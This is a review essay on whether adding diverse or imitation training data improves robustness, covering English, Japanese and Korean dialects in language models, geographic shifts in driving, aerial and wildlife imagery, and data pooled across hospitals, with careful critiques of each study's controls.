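*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 12 existing tests in five English dialects, including African American, Indian and Jamaican English. Native speakers rated a sample of the rewrites highly. When answering without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-v3, one of the five models tested, scored on average about 6 points lower in African American English than in Standard American English.

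Two of the 12 tests account for three quarters of that drop. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 60.9% on arithmetic word problems, and from 81.7% to 54.8% on puzzles about which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the arithmetic drop to about 6 points but increased the pronoun drop to 37 points. Pronoun accuracy was close to 55% in four of the five dialects, not much better than guessing between two answers. These puzzles depend on exact wording, so the rewriting may have spoiled some of them. On several other tests, accuracy was slightly higher on the dialect versions than on the standard ones.

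The gap persists in newer models. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) reran a set of paired reasoning problems in Standard American and African American English on models including GPT-5.5, and found a gap in every model family at every size tested. Yang also tested a popular explanation, that models split unfamiliar spellings into more pieces. When nine models received all text one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four. The gap therefore seems to come mostly from what the models learned in training.

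Yang also found that the same problem written in the two dialects pushed a model's parameters in less similar directions than two unrelated documents in standard English did. Dialect text may therefore teach a model things that additional text in standard English wouldn't.

The widest collection of tests is *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024), which combines existing datasets for 10 text tasks and 281 language varieties. It shows substantial gaps between standard and non-standard varieties, but the datasets vary in quality. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, follow its groupings in their Arabic tests and note that three of the supposed dialects in one dataset overlap heavily with Modern Standard Arabic, so a model can do well on those three without knowing any dialect.

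### A few thousand recordings of Japanese dialects

Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, tested the effect of adding real dialect speech to the training data. They connected the part of Whisper that processes sound to four language models, and trained the connection so that the combined models could translate spoken Japanese into English text. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference version. Every model did worse on dialect than on standard Japanese.

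The basic training set had about 3 million recordings of standard Japanese, mostly from television. For the comparison, the researchers added about 2,400 or 2,640 recordings of people reading sentences in their own dialects. They measured robustness as

robustness = score on dialect / score on standard Japanese,

and the ratio rose for most combinations of model and dialect.

This was very nearly a fixed-budget comparison, because the new recordings made up less than 0.1% of the training set and the models trained for the same number of steps with or without them. The models were also tested on dialects absent from the added recordings. The dialect collection has two halves, with different sentences and different dialects, and the researchers always trained on one half and tested on the other. However, the earlier training of Whisper and the language models may have included the tested dialects.

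Mizumoto and colleagues warn that the ratio of dialect to standard scores overstates the robustness of a model that has got worse at standard Japanese. In their results for one half of the collection, a Japanese language model called LLMJP scored 30.3 on standard text and 23.3 on dialect text, a ratio of 0.77. When it worked from speech, the scores were 20.4 and 15.9, a ratio of 0.78. By this measure the speech version is slightly more robust, though it translates both kinds of Japanese much worse. In the training experiment, scores on standard Japanese moved by up to 2 points in either direction but rose slightly on average, so a drop in standard scores probably doesn't explain the overall gain.

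A bigger concern is that the dialect collection has no speech in standard Japanese, so the researchers used a synthetic voice for the standard half of each test. Training on real people reading aloud may have made the models better at that kind of recording, which would raise their scores on dialect but not on the synthetic voice. The ratio would then rise even if the models had learned nothing about dialects. Adding 2,400 similar recordings in standard Japanese would have shown whether this happened.

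A follow-up from the same company includes this kind of control, but uses synthetic speech. In *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation*, Mitsumori, Mizumoto and Fujita (2026) had a language model rewrite standard sentences in dialect and a synthetic voice with a standard accent read them aloud. For comparison, they instead added the same number of synthetic recordings in the standard language. Either addition doubled the training set, to 5.2 million recordings for Japanese. The table gives BLEU scores on real dialect speech.

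| Training speech | Japanese dialects | Swiss German | Chinese dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real standard speech | 24.2 | 22.4 | 11.6 |
| With synthetic standard speech added | 25.4 | 31.6 | 11.7 |
| With imitation dialect added | 26.2 | 32.5 | 11.7 |

Most of the gain came from having more speech of any kind. Dialect wording added 0.9 points in both Japanese and German, a small effect but larger than chance would produce. Without the control, dialect would have appeared to account for a 10-point gain in German.

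The imitations had no dialect accent, which limited what models could learn from them. One model failed to recognise the ordinary Japanese word for "red" when a speaker from Tsugaru, in the far north of Japan's main island, said it with a local accent. The missing accent probably also explains the Chinese result. Chinese characters don't show regional pronunciation, so the synthetic voice read the dialect sentences much as it would have read standard ones.

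### Understanding a dialect and writing it

A model may understand a customer who writes "kindly prepone the delivery" (Indian English for bringing it forward) and still answer in American English. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) studied both how well models understand dialects and how well they write in them. They further trained three open models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, including those of India, Nigeria, Jamaica and Hong Kong. They then trained the models on ordinary instructions and answers to restore their usefulness as assistants.

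The tests of understanding were GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and VALUE, a version of GLUE in African American English. The scores below are from before the extra training and after both rounds.

| Model | GLUE, before and after | VALUE, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4%, 64.0% | 56.1%, 65.6% | 12.3, −1.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9%, 49.3% | 43.2%, 43.8% | 9.7, 5.5 points |
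| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8%, 50.8% | 52.8%, 43.7% | 10.0, 7.1 points |

The gap narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen clearly improved in African American English. Llama barely changed in the dialect and got worse in standard English. A difference in points, like a ratio, can look better when a model gets worse. Gemma's gap narrowed only because it lost 12 points in standard English and 9 in African American English.

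This experiment did not hold the amount of data fixed. Painter and colleagues do not describe a model trained on 20 million tokens of standard English and then on the same instructions, so even Qwen's gain may not be due to the dialects. After training on the dialect text but before training on the instructions, all three models scored lower on VALUE than they had at the start.

Reading dialects also did almost nothing to help the models write them. Their answers contained very few dialect features until the researchers trained them on examples written in a particular variety. The researchers made these examples by applying grammatical rules for Australian, Indian or Northern British English to ordinary answers. People familiar with each variety then compared a Llama model trained this way with an ordinary one. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-trained model more dialectal in 84% of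 comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. Each variety had just two judges, none of them specialists.

Next, the researchers rewarded models for using dialect features, as counted by a classifier that recognises 135 of them. Of the three such methods compared, the one that raised this count most produced the writing that judges found least dialectal. In one answer, a model meant to write Northern British English described advice that fits "me core values". Many northern speakers do say "me" for "my", but formal prose with a few such features scattered through it doesn't sound like a real speaker.

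### Training on invented dialects

Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to prepare translation models for dialects without using any dialect sentences, in *DialUp! Modeling the Language Continuum by Adapting Models to Dialects*. They worked with six groups of related languages and dialects, each with one well-resourced member such as Italian, Hindi or Turkish, and generated artificial dialects from that member's text. A program goes through the language's sounds, word endings and small grammatical words, and has a probability θ of replacing each with a similar-sounding alternative. A higher θ gives a more distant dialect. Each replacement applies throughout an artificial dialect, roughly as real sound changes do. For example, the Italian for "Paul accepts reluctantly", "Paul accetta con riluttanza", became "Paul acceddu gen riluttanza".

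Every model trained for one pass on 100,000 sentences from the well-resourced language, paired with English translations. Only the alterations differed, so this is a fixed-budget comparison. The table shows average BLEU scores for translation into English from the languages and dialects that each model handled poorly at the start.

| Further training | M2M, a translation model | Aya-23, a general language model |
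|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| Unaltered text | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Text with random changes | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Artificial dialects | +4.1 | +3.2 |

Random changes to letters and words did no better than unaltered text, so the benefit came from variation that resembles real dialects. Most of that benefit apparently came from learning to undo sound changes. In tests on languages related to Hindi, altering the sounds alone worked about as well as altering sounds, endings and small words together.

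This is good evidence that a model can learn to handle dialects it wasn't trained on. The original training data for both models may have included some of the test languages, but the comparison versions had the same original training. The gains varied widely, from 11.5 points for M2M on Romance languages such as Sicilian to 1.0 on Arabic dialects. Arabic spelling hides many differences in pronunciation, and the Arabic test sentences were close to the standard language. The researchers acknowledge that even after a gain of 4 points, many of the translations would be of little use.

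Bafna and colleagues also tested a method that requires knowledge of each dialect. Before translation, they used word lists to replace the dialect's small grammatical words, such as "with" or "the", with their equivalents in the well-resourced language. For the relatives of Hindi, this raised M2M's scores by 12.0 points, while training on artificial dialects raised them by 5.0. For the Romance languages, replacing words raised scores by 8.0 points and training raised them by 11.5. In both groups, combining the methods raised scores more than either did alone, so general tolerance of variation and knowledge of a particular dialect seem to help in partly different ways.

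### Why altered text helps

Srivastava and Chiang compared several ways of altering training text, using Llama-2-7B, an older open model. They trained it further on web text in German, Italian and Arabic, for 2,500 steps each time. They left the text unchanged for one version of the model. For the others, they added random spelling errors, applied the sound changes from DialUp, or broke up or replaced words in unusual ways. They then trained simple classifiers on top of each model, using only standard-language examples, and tested the classifiers on dialects.

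Because the source text and the number of steps were the same throughout, this comparison also holds the amount of training fixed. The table averages the published scores over three tasks per language, such as recognising what a user is asking for or sorting texts by topic. (Some are accuracies and some a related measure, so only the differences mean much.)

| Dialects of | No further training | Unaltered standard text | Random spelling errors | Sound changes |
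|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39.5 | 41.4 | 45.2 | 43.1 |
| Italian | 46.7 | 49.6 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| Arabic | 59.6 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 61.8 |

Across all nine tasks, training on unaltered standard text improved dialect scores by 2.8 points, and training on text with spelling errors, the best method, improved them by 4.3. About two thirds of the 4.3-point gain therefore required no variation in the text. Llama-2 had been trained on relatively little text in these languages, and more standard text helped with their dialects too. Altering the text added no further gain in Arabic but tripled the gain in German.

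To find out why, the researchers measured how well each model predicted ordinary text and how similar its internal representations were for a standard sentence and its dialect version. When models were trained on unaltered text, their dialect scores tended to rise where prediction had improved (a correlation of 0.38). When they were trained on text with spelling errors, their scores rose where the two representations had become more similar (0.81) and had no relation to prediction (0.01). Unaltered text seems to help by improving a model's command of the language, while misspelled text seems to help by teaching it to treat different spellings as the same word.

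This explanation fits the languages fairly well. Dialect spellings break German and Italian words into more pieces than standard spellings do, but they hardly change how the model divides Arabic words. The explanation is incomplete, though, because German gained more than Italian even though its dialects add fewer extra pieces.

Random errors did not help in DialUp but were the best method in Srivastava and Chiang's study. A likely reason is that the tasks differ. To recognise that someone wants to set an alarm, a model may need only one or two familiar words, and general tolerance of odd spelling may be enough to find them. A translation model has to work out nearly every word, which is easier if it has learned how sounds tend to change. The training also differed, since Bafna and colleagues trained on translation and Srivastava and Chiang on predicting text. Nobody has varied the task and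 the type of training separately to see which matters.

### Real dialect data against imitations

The most direct comparison comes from Korean. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, trained copies of one 27-billion-parameter model on 8,600 examples of real dialect or 8,600 imitations, with the same settings, and tested them on five regional dialects. Han asked how much of the benefit of real data the imitations recovered:

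recovery = (score with imitations − starting score) / (score with real data − starting score).

When the models had to turn dialect into standard Korean, real data raised their score, which measures overlap with the correct answer in short runs of characters, from 50.7 to 80.1. Imitations raised it to 69.6, which is 64% of the gain from real data, and a second run with imitations reached 70% of that gain. The share of sentences the models got exactly right rose from 2.2% to 24.7% with real data but only to 11.7% with imitations, or 42% of the gain. Tripling the number of imitations to 26,600 did not improve understanding.

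These percentages probably overstate how well imitations replace real data. Both sets of examples also taught the model the task and the answer format, and Han did not train a model on 8,600 standard-language examples to measure that effect. The imitations contained some local knowledge too, because Han took the rules for making them from a real collection of dialect speech. They covered the same five regions as the test, so the test did not measure performance on unseen dialects.

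Han withheld a fifth of the known dialect forms from the rules used to imitate dialect. The model's use of those forms in writing recovered 91.8% of the benefit of real data when the rules included them, but only 8.1% when they were left out. Leaving them out did not harm the model's understanding. A model can apparently get better at understanding a dialect without learning its particular words, but it won't use words that its training data never contained.

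Han also found that imitation dialect could score higher than real dialect when the score was built from the same word list as the imitations. On one such score, which measured whether the model's writing matched the right region, the larger set of imitations recovered 119%. Comparing the writing with what Korean speakers had actually said lowered the estimate to 72%.

General tolerance therefore explains part of the benefit, since artificial dialects helped in DialUp without any local data, but real dialect data adds a benefit that imitations have not matched. How the two compare on unseen dialects is still unknown. Researchers could test this with the Japanese collection by adding 2,400 real recordings from half of the dialects to one model's training set, 2,400 imitations of the same sentences to a second model's, and 2,400 recordings in standard Japanese to a third's, then testing all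 three models on the other half of the dialects.

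## Aerial photographs, driving and wildlife cameras

Photographs from cars, aircraft and wildlife cameras usually come with a location, so researchers can hold back a whole city or a set of cameras and know that the task's training data included nothing from there. With a language model, it is hard to be sure that the training data included nothing in a particular dialect.

### Streets the model remembers

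Many standard tests don't reserve separate locations for testing. Poh, Rösch and Stiller examined NAVSIM, a popular test in which a model plans a car's path through recorded street scenes, in *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026). They found that 89.6% of the test scenes lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They then divided the same four cities (Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore) into separate training and test areas, trained models on the original and new splits, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set.

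Three models that use cameras scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they were trained only in other areas. A control model with no cameras or other sensors lost 1.5 points. For the model with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points where a training car had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Two of the models drew stretches of road that were not visible to any camera, so they had evidently memorized streets.

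Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from the original training set. Two camera-based models then lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other three cities. Those three still had their own training data, so the experiment can't show how much the Pittsburgh data would have helped in a city with no training data of its own.

Results like these show that cities differ, but not that training on a mix of cities helps. *UniTraj* (2024), a study of predicting how vehicles will move, took 10,000 examples from each of several cities and found that a model did worse outside the city it had trained on. It recommends collecting more geographically diverse data, but that experiment did not include a mixed training set of the same size. Jaiswal compared mixed and unmixed sets, but measured error against each model's own internal summary of a scene, so the models' errors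 are not quite on the same scale and a lower error does not necessarily mean better driving.

### One, two or three driving environments

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained models to steer in a simulator built from real driving recordings. They described each environment by five factors: rural or urban roads, season, weather, day or night, and whether other road users were cars or animals. One model trained on rural roads in dry summer daylight. A second added rural roads at night, and a third added urban roads by day. The table shows their success rates in summer, except where it gives another season.

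| Test setting | Rural day | Rural day and night | Rural day and night, urban day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, dry, day | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Urban, dry, day | 60.6% | 70.1% | in training |
| Urban, rain, day | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Rural, dry, night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Rural, dry, spring, animals | 99.3% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Rural, snow, winter | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

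The second model had no urban training data, so its rise from 60.6% to 70.1% on urban roads is a gain in an unseen setting. But the added variety was darkness, and none of the five factors is a location. The closest to geography is road type. Adding urban roads did help with urban roads in the rain, which were still missing from training.

Mallak and Maalouf describe some experiments with a fixed total amount of training data and others with a growing amount, but they don't say how many recordings they used to train each of these three models, so the second model may have trained on more.

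Each score also comes from only about 100 simulated drives, so changes of a few points could be chance, and even the 9.5-point gain is somewhat uncertain. The first model did much better on urban roads at night (84.8%) than in dry daylight, which suggests that something about those particular daylight recordings made them hard.

Mallak and Maalouf also report that training on 14 recordings instead of 5 raised average success in unfamiliar settings by 11.8 points, but this comparison also changed the season, since the 5 recordings came from spring and the 14 from summer. With summer recordings both times, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. Replacing the model trained from scratch with one that used image features from BLIP-2, a model pretrained on large amounts of other data, produced a much larger gain with the same 14 recordings, from 57.2% to 88.5%.

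### Building changes across France

*FOTBCD* (Moubane, 2026) introduced a dataset for detecting new and demolished buildings in pairs of aerial photographs taken years apart. It has 27,871 pairs from 28 French departments, three of which supply only validation and test data. Moubane trained the same kind of model on this dataset and on two older ones, LEVIR-CD+ from Texas and WHU-CD from Christchurch, New Zealand. A model's score is the area marked as changed in both its output and the correct answer, divided by the area marked in either, so a perfect score is 1.

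| Trained on | Tested in France | Tested in Texas | Tested in Christchurch |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 25 departments | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Texas, 20 areas | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Christchurch, one city | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Moubane concludes that geographic diversity is a key factor in how well a model performs elsewhere. The Christchurch results fit this conclusion, since the French model beat the Texan one there. The Texas results contradict it, because a model trained on a single city scored 0.73 and the French model scored 0.30. The 0.73 may be a mistake, because the paper's text describes large losses between the Texas and Christchurch collections in both directions. If the score is correct, the least diverse collection produced the best transfer in the table.

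Dataset size could also explain the result. Every model trained for 50,000 steps with the same batch size, so the number of training examples was the same for each, counting repeats. But the French collection has about 7 times as many unique pixels as the Texan one and 15 times as many as the Christchurch one, so images were repeated far more often in training the other models.

Label quality also differs. Software produced the French training labels from changes in a national map database, while people checked the test labels by hand. Moubane believes that errors in the training labels did little harm, but did not test this by training a model on corrected labels. Noisy labels would have made the French model worse, so they can't explain its success in Christchurch. Differences in what counts as a change could explain some of the failures, since the Texan labels focus on new construction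 and the French ones also include demolition.

The model scored 0.82 in held-back departments, so it works in new parts of France photographed in the same national survey. To show that variety was the reason, Moubane would need to train one model on pairs from 5 departments and another on the same number of pairs from 25, then test both on the same three departments.

### Six continents or one

Satellite images allow a cleaner experiment, because a satellite photographs every continent in the same way. In *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) built seven training sets of 700,000 unlabelled images each. Six came from a single continent and the seventh drew equally on all six. They trained a separate model on each set to fill in hidden parts of the images. They then trained each model on a few thousand labelled images from around the world to recognise land uses such as solar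 farms and swimming pools, once by training only a new last layer and once by retraining the whole network.

| First-round images | Accuracy, last layer only | Accuracy, whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 33% | 66% |
| North America | 32% | 63% |
| South America | 27% | 62% |
| Asia | 27% | 60% |
| Equal mix of six continents | 23% | 54% |
| Oceania | 23% | 46% |
| Africa | 15% | 30% |
| None | 12% | 22% |

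With the budget fixed, the most geographically diverse training set ranked fifth of seven. When the researchers retrained the whole network, its score almost exactly matched the average of the six single-continent scores. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with web sources, where the result for a mixture fell between the results for its component sources. Training on images from the test continent gave no special advantage either. The training sets ranked in nearly the same order on each continent's land-use test, and the African set came last even on African images.

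Kaur and colleagues looked for a better explanation across ten training sets, their own seven and three existing ones. They measured how evenly each set covered the continents using entropy,

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the share of images from continent k. Its correlation with performance was 0.42, which could easily be chance with ten sets. They then applied the same formula within each image, with p_k as the share of pixels in each of 100 brightness ranges, and averaged the results. This time the correlation was 0.84. Europe scored 2.46 on this measure and Africa 1.61.

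A model may learn more from a busy image than from a plain one, such as a stretch of empty desert. But ten sets is a small sample, and Europe and Africa differ in many other ways. Training again on African images that are as busy as the European ones could test the idea.

An earlier paper from the same group, *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Purohit, Muhawenayo and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that globally balanced samples usually beat samples from forests alone, and sometimes beat samples from around large cities. The three balanced samples, one drawn at random, one by continent and one by type of habitat, performed about equally well.

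One paper varied the type of land in the training data, such as forest or city, and the other varied the continent. A model trained only on forest has never seen farmland, whereas a single continent contains most types of land. City samples worked as well as balanced ones for detecting crops but much worse for naming ecological zones. The model for naming zones received only latitude and longitude, so gaps in geographic coverage presumably mattered more there. With thousands of labelled examples in the second round, the differences between samples mostly disappeared.

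### New wildlife cameras

A wildlife camera photographs the same clearing for months, so a model can learn to rely on the background instead of the animals. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) keeps the training and test cameras separate for this reason. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a study of Canadian parks in which accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones.

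Ramanujan and colleagues found that the number of pictures in the first round of training mattered most for robustness to new cameras. For the second round, they used a version of the iWildCam data with about 130,000 photographs of 182 kinds of animal. With only 5,000 first-round pictures, robustness was about the same as with no first round, but with 25,000 it clearly improved.

The detail of the labels had the second-largest effect. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones reduced robustness slightly, and even 5 very broad classes kept some of the benefit. Drawing each class from more subtypes, such as more breeds of dog, made no difference. The source of the photographs made no difference either, since 150,000 from ImageNet worked as well as 150,000 from iNaturalist, a collection of wild species. The same number of computer-generated pictures in the style of photographs worked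 equally well, but abstract fractal patterns did worse.

However, more pretraining images eventually stopped helping. The original CLIP models had about 300 times as many pretraining images as models trained on ImageNet but fell on the same line, so they had no additional effective robustness. The researchers also didn't vary which countries the images came from, so the results provide little evidence about geographic diversity.

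Later work limits how far the finding applies. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, began with a simple two-class model and proved that the weights it ends up with are

final weights = w* + P(w₀),

where w₀ is the set of weights left by the first round, w* depends only on the second-round data, and P keeps only the part of w₀ that the second-round data has no bearing on. Suppose that every second-round photograph was taken by day. What the model learned about darkness in the first round then survives. But if most foxes in those photographs stand in snow, the model will learn to associate foxes with snow whatever the first round taught it.

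Experiments with real networks followed the same pattern. The first round of training helped with pictures unlike those in the second round, such as sketches, but barely helped when the new pictures resembled those in the second round. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, none of 55 pretrained models had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, although one had been trained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

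Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that unseen groups nearly always present the first kind of problem, and groups with a small share of the data typically present the second. A large first round of training may therefore help a model at a new camera but not correct the bias from a second-round training set that under-represents some regions. On satellite images from later years and several regions, first-round training and a method for correcting bias each helped, and they tended to fix different mistakes.

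Fergus's own experiment supports the emphasis on the first round. Fergus further trained DeepFaune, an open model from a French consortium, on 42,719 animal pictures sorted into 28 British classes. On 20,212 images from a British citizen-science project, the adapted model was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the latest DeepFaune. Much of that gap came from the labels, because DeepFaune has a single "squirrel" label for red and grey squirrels. When Fergus scored both models using DeepFaune's coarser labels, DeepFaune did slightly better than the adapted model, at 91.4%.

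Using a tenth of the British pictures gave about the same accuracy, but starting from DeepFaune's newer base model closed most of the remaining gap. The local pictures had mainly taught the model local distinctions, which helps people who have to protect red squirrels and control grey ones. The newer base model differs in more than its training data, so the experiment can't show that it did better because of the amount of training data.

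### Can distance predict which country to add?

If some countries' data transfers better than others', a developer would like to know which before paying for it. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, measured how far apart two countries' datasets are using optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match the items in one set with those in the other. In its simplest form, the cost of matching two items is

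cost = λ × (difference in content) + (1 − λ) × (difference in location),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. In an invented example, pictures A and B from one country have to be matched with C and D from another. If A–C costs 1, B–D costs 2, A–D costs 4 and B–C costs 3, the cheapest matching is A–C and B–D, and the distance is their average, 1.5.

The distance between two countries can be measured on the map or between learned summaries of what each place is like, which need only coordinates. The researchers trained a model on each country, tested it in the others, and measured how much less accurate it was than a locally trained model. The table shows the rank correlation between each type of distance and this loss of accuracy.

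| Data | Content and learned location | Map distance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr photographs | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Flickr text | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Satellite images | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| GeoDE | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Geographic distance was a poor predictor throughout. The combined measure was much better, but it was weakest on GeoDE, the only one of the four datasets built around household objects. The learned summary also came from a model trained on Flickr photographs, which may have improved its results on the Flickr data.

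Zhang and colleagues tested which countries a developer should combine in a training set fixed at 2,000 Flickr photographs. They trained models on photographs from one, two or five countries and tested them in China, Brazil or the United States, always excluding the target country from the training set. Choosing countries by distance always beat choosing them at random, but it did not always beat spreading the 2,000 photographs across every available country. The best version of the distance measure depended on the target country.

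Using more countries improved accuracy in China, barely changed it in Brazil and lowered it in the United States. Canada was the closest match for the United States on every measure, so each further country replaced Canadian photographs with less suitable ones. China may have had no such close match, in which case several partly similar countries would have covered more of what the model needed. For Brazil, the method chose countries that complemented one another, including Argentina, Colombia, France and Portugal, rather than just the nearest ones. The method doesn't determine how many countries to use, and in these tests the best number was clear only after training.

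## Patients, hospitals and faces

A hospital with too few records to train a model for its own patients may add records from other hospitals. These records bring in new patients, but also different scanners, laboratories and ways of recording diagnoses. If a model improves because its training data covers more equipment, that is little evidence of how well it will work for a new group of patients.

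### A hospital that runs out of records

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, used records from 12 American hospitals in a large intensive-care dataset. They trained models to predict which patients would die, with 1,500 patient stays from each hospital for training and 400 for testing. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

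Adding a second hospital's records to the training data could help or hurt. Records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

A larger training set normally makes a model better, but each borrowed record also makes the set less like the hospital's own patients. In the simplest case, the mismatch between a training set and the hospital's patients is a weighted average,

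mismatch = (own records / all records) × own mismatch + (borrowed records / all records) × borrowed mismatch.

Suppose a hospital's own records have a mismatch of 0 with its patients, and borrowed records have a mismatch of 0.4. Adding 4,500 borrowed records to 1,500 of its own raises the average mismatch to 0.3. The hospital benefits only if having four times as much data helps the model more than the added mismatch hurts it. Real measures of mismatch don't combine by simple averaging, but Shen and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of them, adding a new source increases the mismatch whenever that source is different enough.

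The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell another hospital's records from the home hospital's, so that they could predict how well a model would do at the home hospital without training one for every combination. The classifier's average score on the other hospital's records is about 0.5 if the two sets look alike and close to 1 if they are easy to tell apart. Models trained at a hospital with a high score tended to do worse at the home hospital, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and accounted for about 9% of the variation. None of the differences in patients' age, sex or race correlated significantly with performance, although the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53%.

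Similarity between hospitals is a weak guide to which records to add, but it can still be useful for choosing between extremes. At hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding the same number of records from a mixture of all the other hospitals, the most varied addition, left it at 0.842. These differences are small for test sets that probably included only 20 to 40 deaths each. The type of model also mattered, since a neural network at hospital 443 improved slightly even with records from the three least similar hospitals.

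The effect on accuracy gaps between patient groups was inconsistent. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals cut the gap at hospital 443 from 33 points to 5, but widened it at hospital 199 from 20 points to 45. Shen and colleagues think the groups at hospital 199 were too small to measure reliably.

### When the hospital gives away the diagnosis

Adding data from another hospital can also lead a model to rely on a misleading cue. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four collections of chest X-rays, three from the United States and one from Spain. For each of nine diagnostic labels, they trained one model on images from a single hospital and another on those images plus images from a second hospital. They tested both models on images from both hospitals, split the test images into four groups (patients with and without the disease at each hospital),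 and recorded the accuracy of the worst group.

Adding images from the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%). This is surprising because the test included that hospital, so the new images should have been highly relevant. When the researchers kept the training set at its original size, the share rose to 51%.

Their explanation is that disease rates differ between hospitals. Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, appears in 9.25% of the images in one hospital's collection and 0.31% in another's. A model trained on both can make fewer mistakes overall by working out which hospital an image came from and predicting pneumothorax more readily for the first. It will then raise more false alarms there and miss more real cases at the second.

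Models can easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Given only an 8 × 8 pixel patch from the centre of an X-ray, a network picked the right collection out of four 73% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Even models trained only to find disease stored enough information to tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals they had not trained on. In 37 of the 47 cases that got worse, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis fitted the hospital's pattern and fell for those whose diagnosis went against it, as would happen if the model relied on the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

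The simplest remedy is to remove some images of healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals have the same disease rate. With the size of the training set fixed, adding a second hospital then did harm in only 16% of cases, down from 51%. So the mismatch in disease rates caused most of the harm, and mixing hospitals is usually safe once the rates are equal. But removing images can also make results worse when it shrinks the training set, as it did in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had already helped.

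The choice of measure makes these results look worse than they might in a clinic. The median accuracy for the worst group was 16% for pneumonia, so many of the models were missing most of the cases at one hospital or the other. Lowering the score at which a model reports disease would catch more cases, and might undo some of the harm from adding a hospital with little disease. Compton and colleagues also note an earlier study in which combining two hospital sources improved average accuracy, which can rise even when accuracy for the worst group falls.

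### Groups that need their own data and groups that don't

A hospital with a fixed budget for labelled images might spend it on equal numbers of men and women, or of old and young patients. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested whether such balancing helps. They trained models on a random part of a dataset, then trained them further on sets of a fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The data included chest X-rays, pictures of skin lesions and online comments.

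Including a group's own data in further training improved accuracy for some groups but not others. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether they made up all or none of the further training data. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training included none from that source. Across all groups, the fitted change in accuracy between a 0% and a 100% share of the further training data ranged from 0 to 14 points.

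Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for why a group gains from a larger share of the training data: it was rare in the first round of training, the model did badly on it, or it had an unusual rate of disease. None consistently predicted the results. For example, X-rays of patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the first round, but increasing their share in the second brought no improvement.

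The researchers propose instead that whether a model needs examples from both groups depends on how far apart it places them internally. If the lists of numbers a network computes from X-rays of men with fluid around the lungs are similar to its lists for women with the same condition, a rule learned from men will also work for women. The model needs examples from both if the lists form separate clusters.

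They measured the separation with total variation distance, the largest difference between two groups in the probability that an image's list falls in any given region. It is 0 when the groups overlap completely and 1 when they don't overlap at all. They always compared people with the same diagnosis, so that a difference in disease rates would not count as separation. If this distance is at most ε, and two models differ only in the last layer, they prove that

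change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

For instance, if ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the training mix can't move either group's accuracy by more than 4 points. The proof shows that groups with little separation are insensitive to their share of the training data, but it doesn't show that well-separated groups must be sensitive to theirs.

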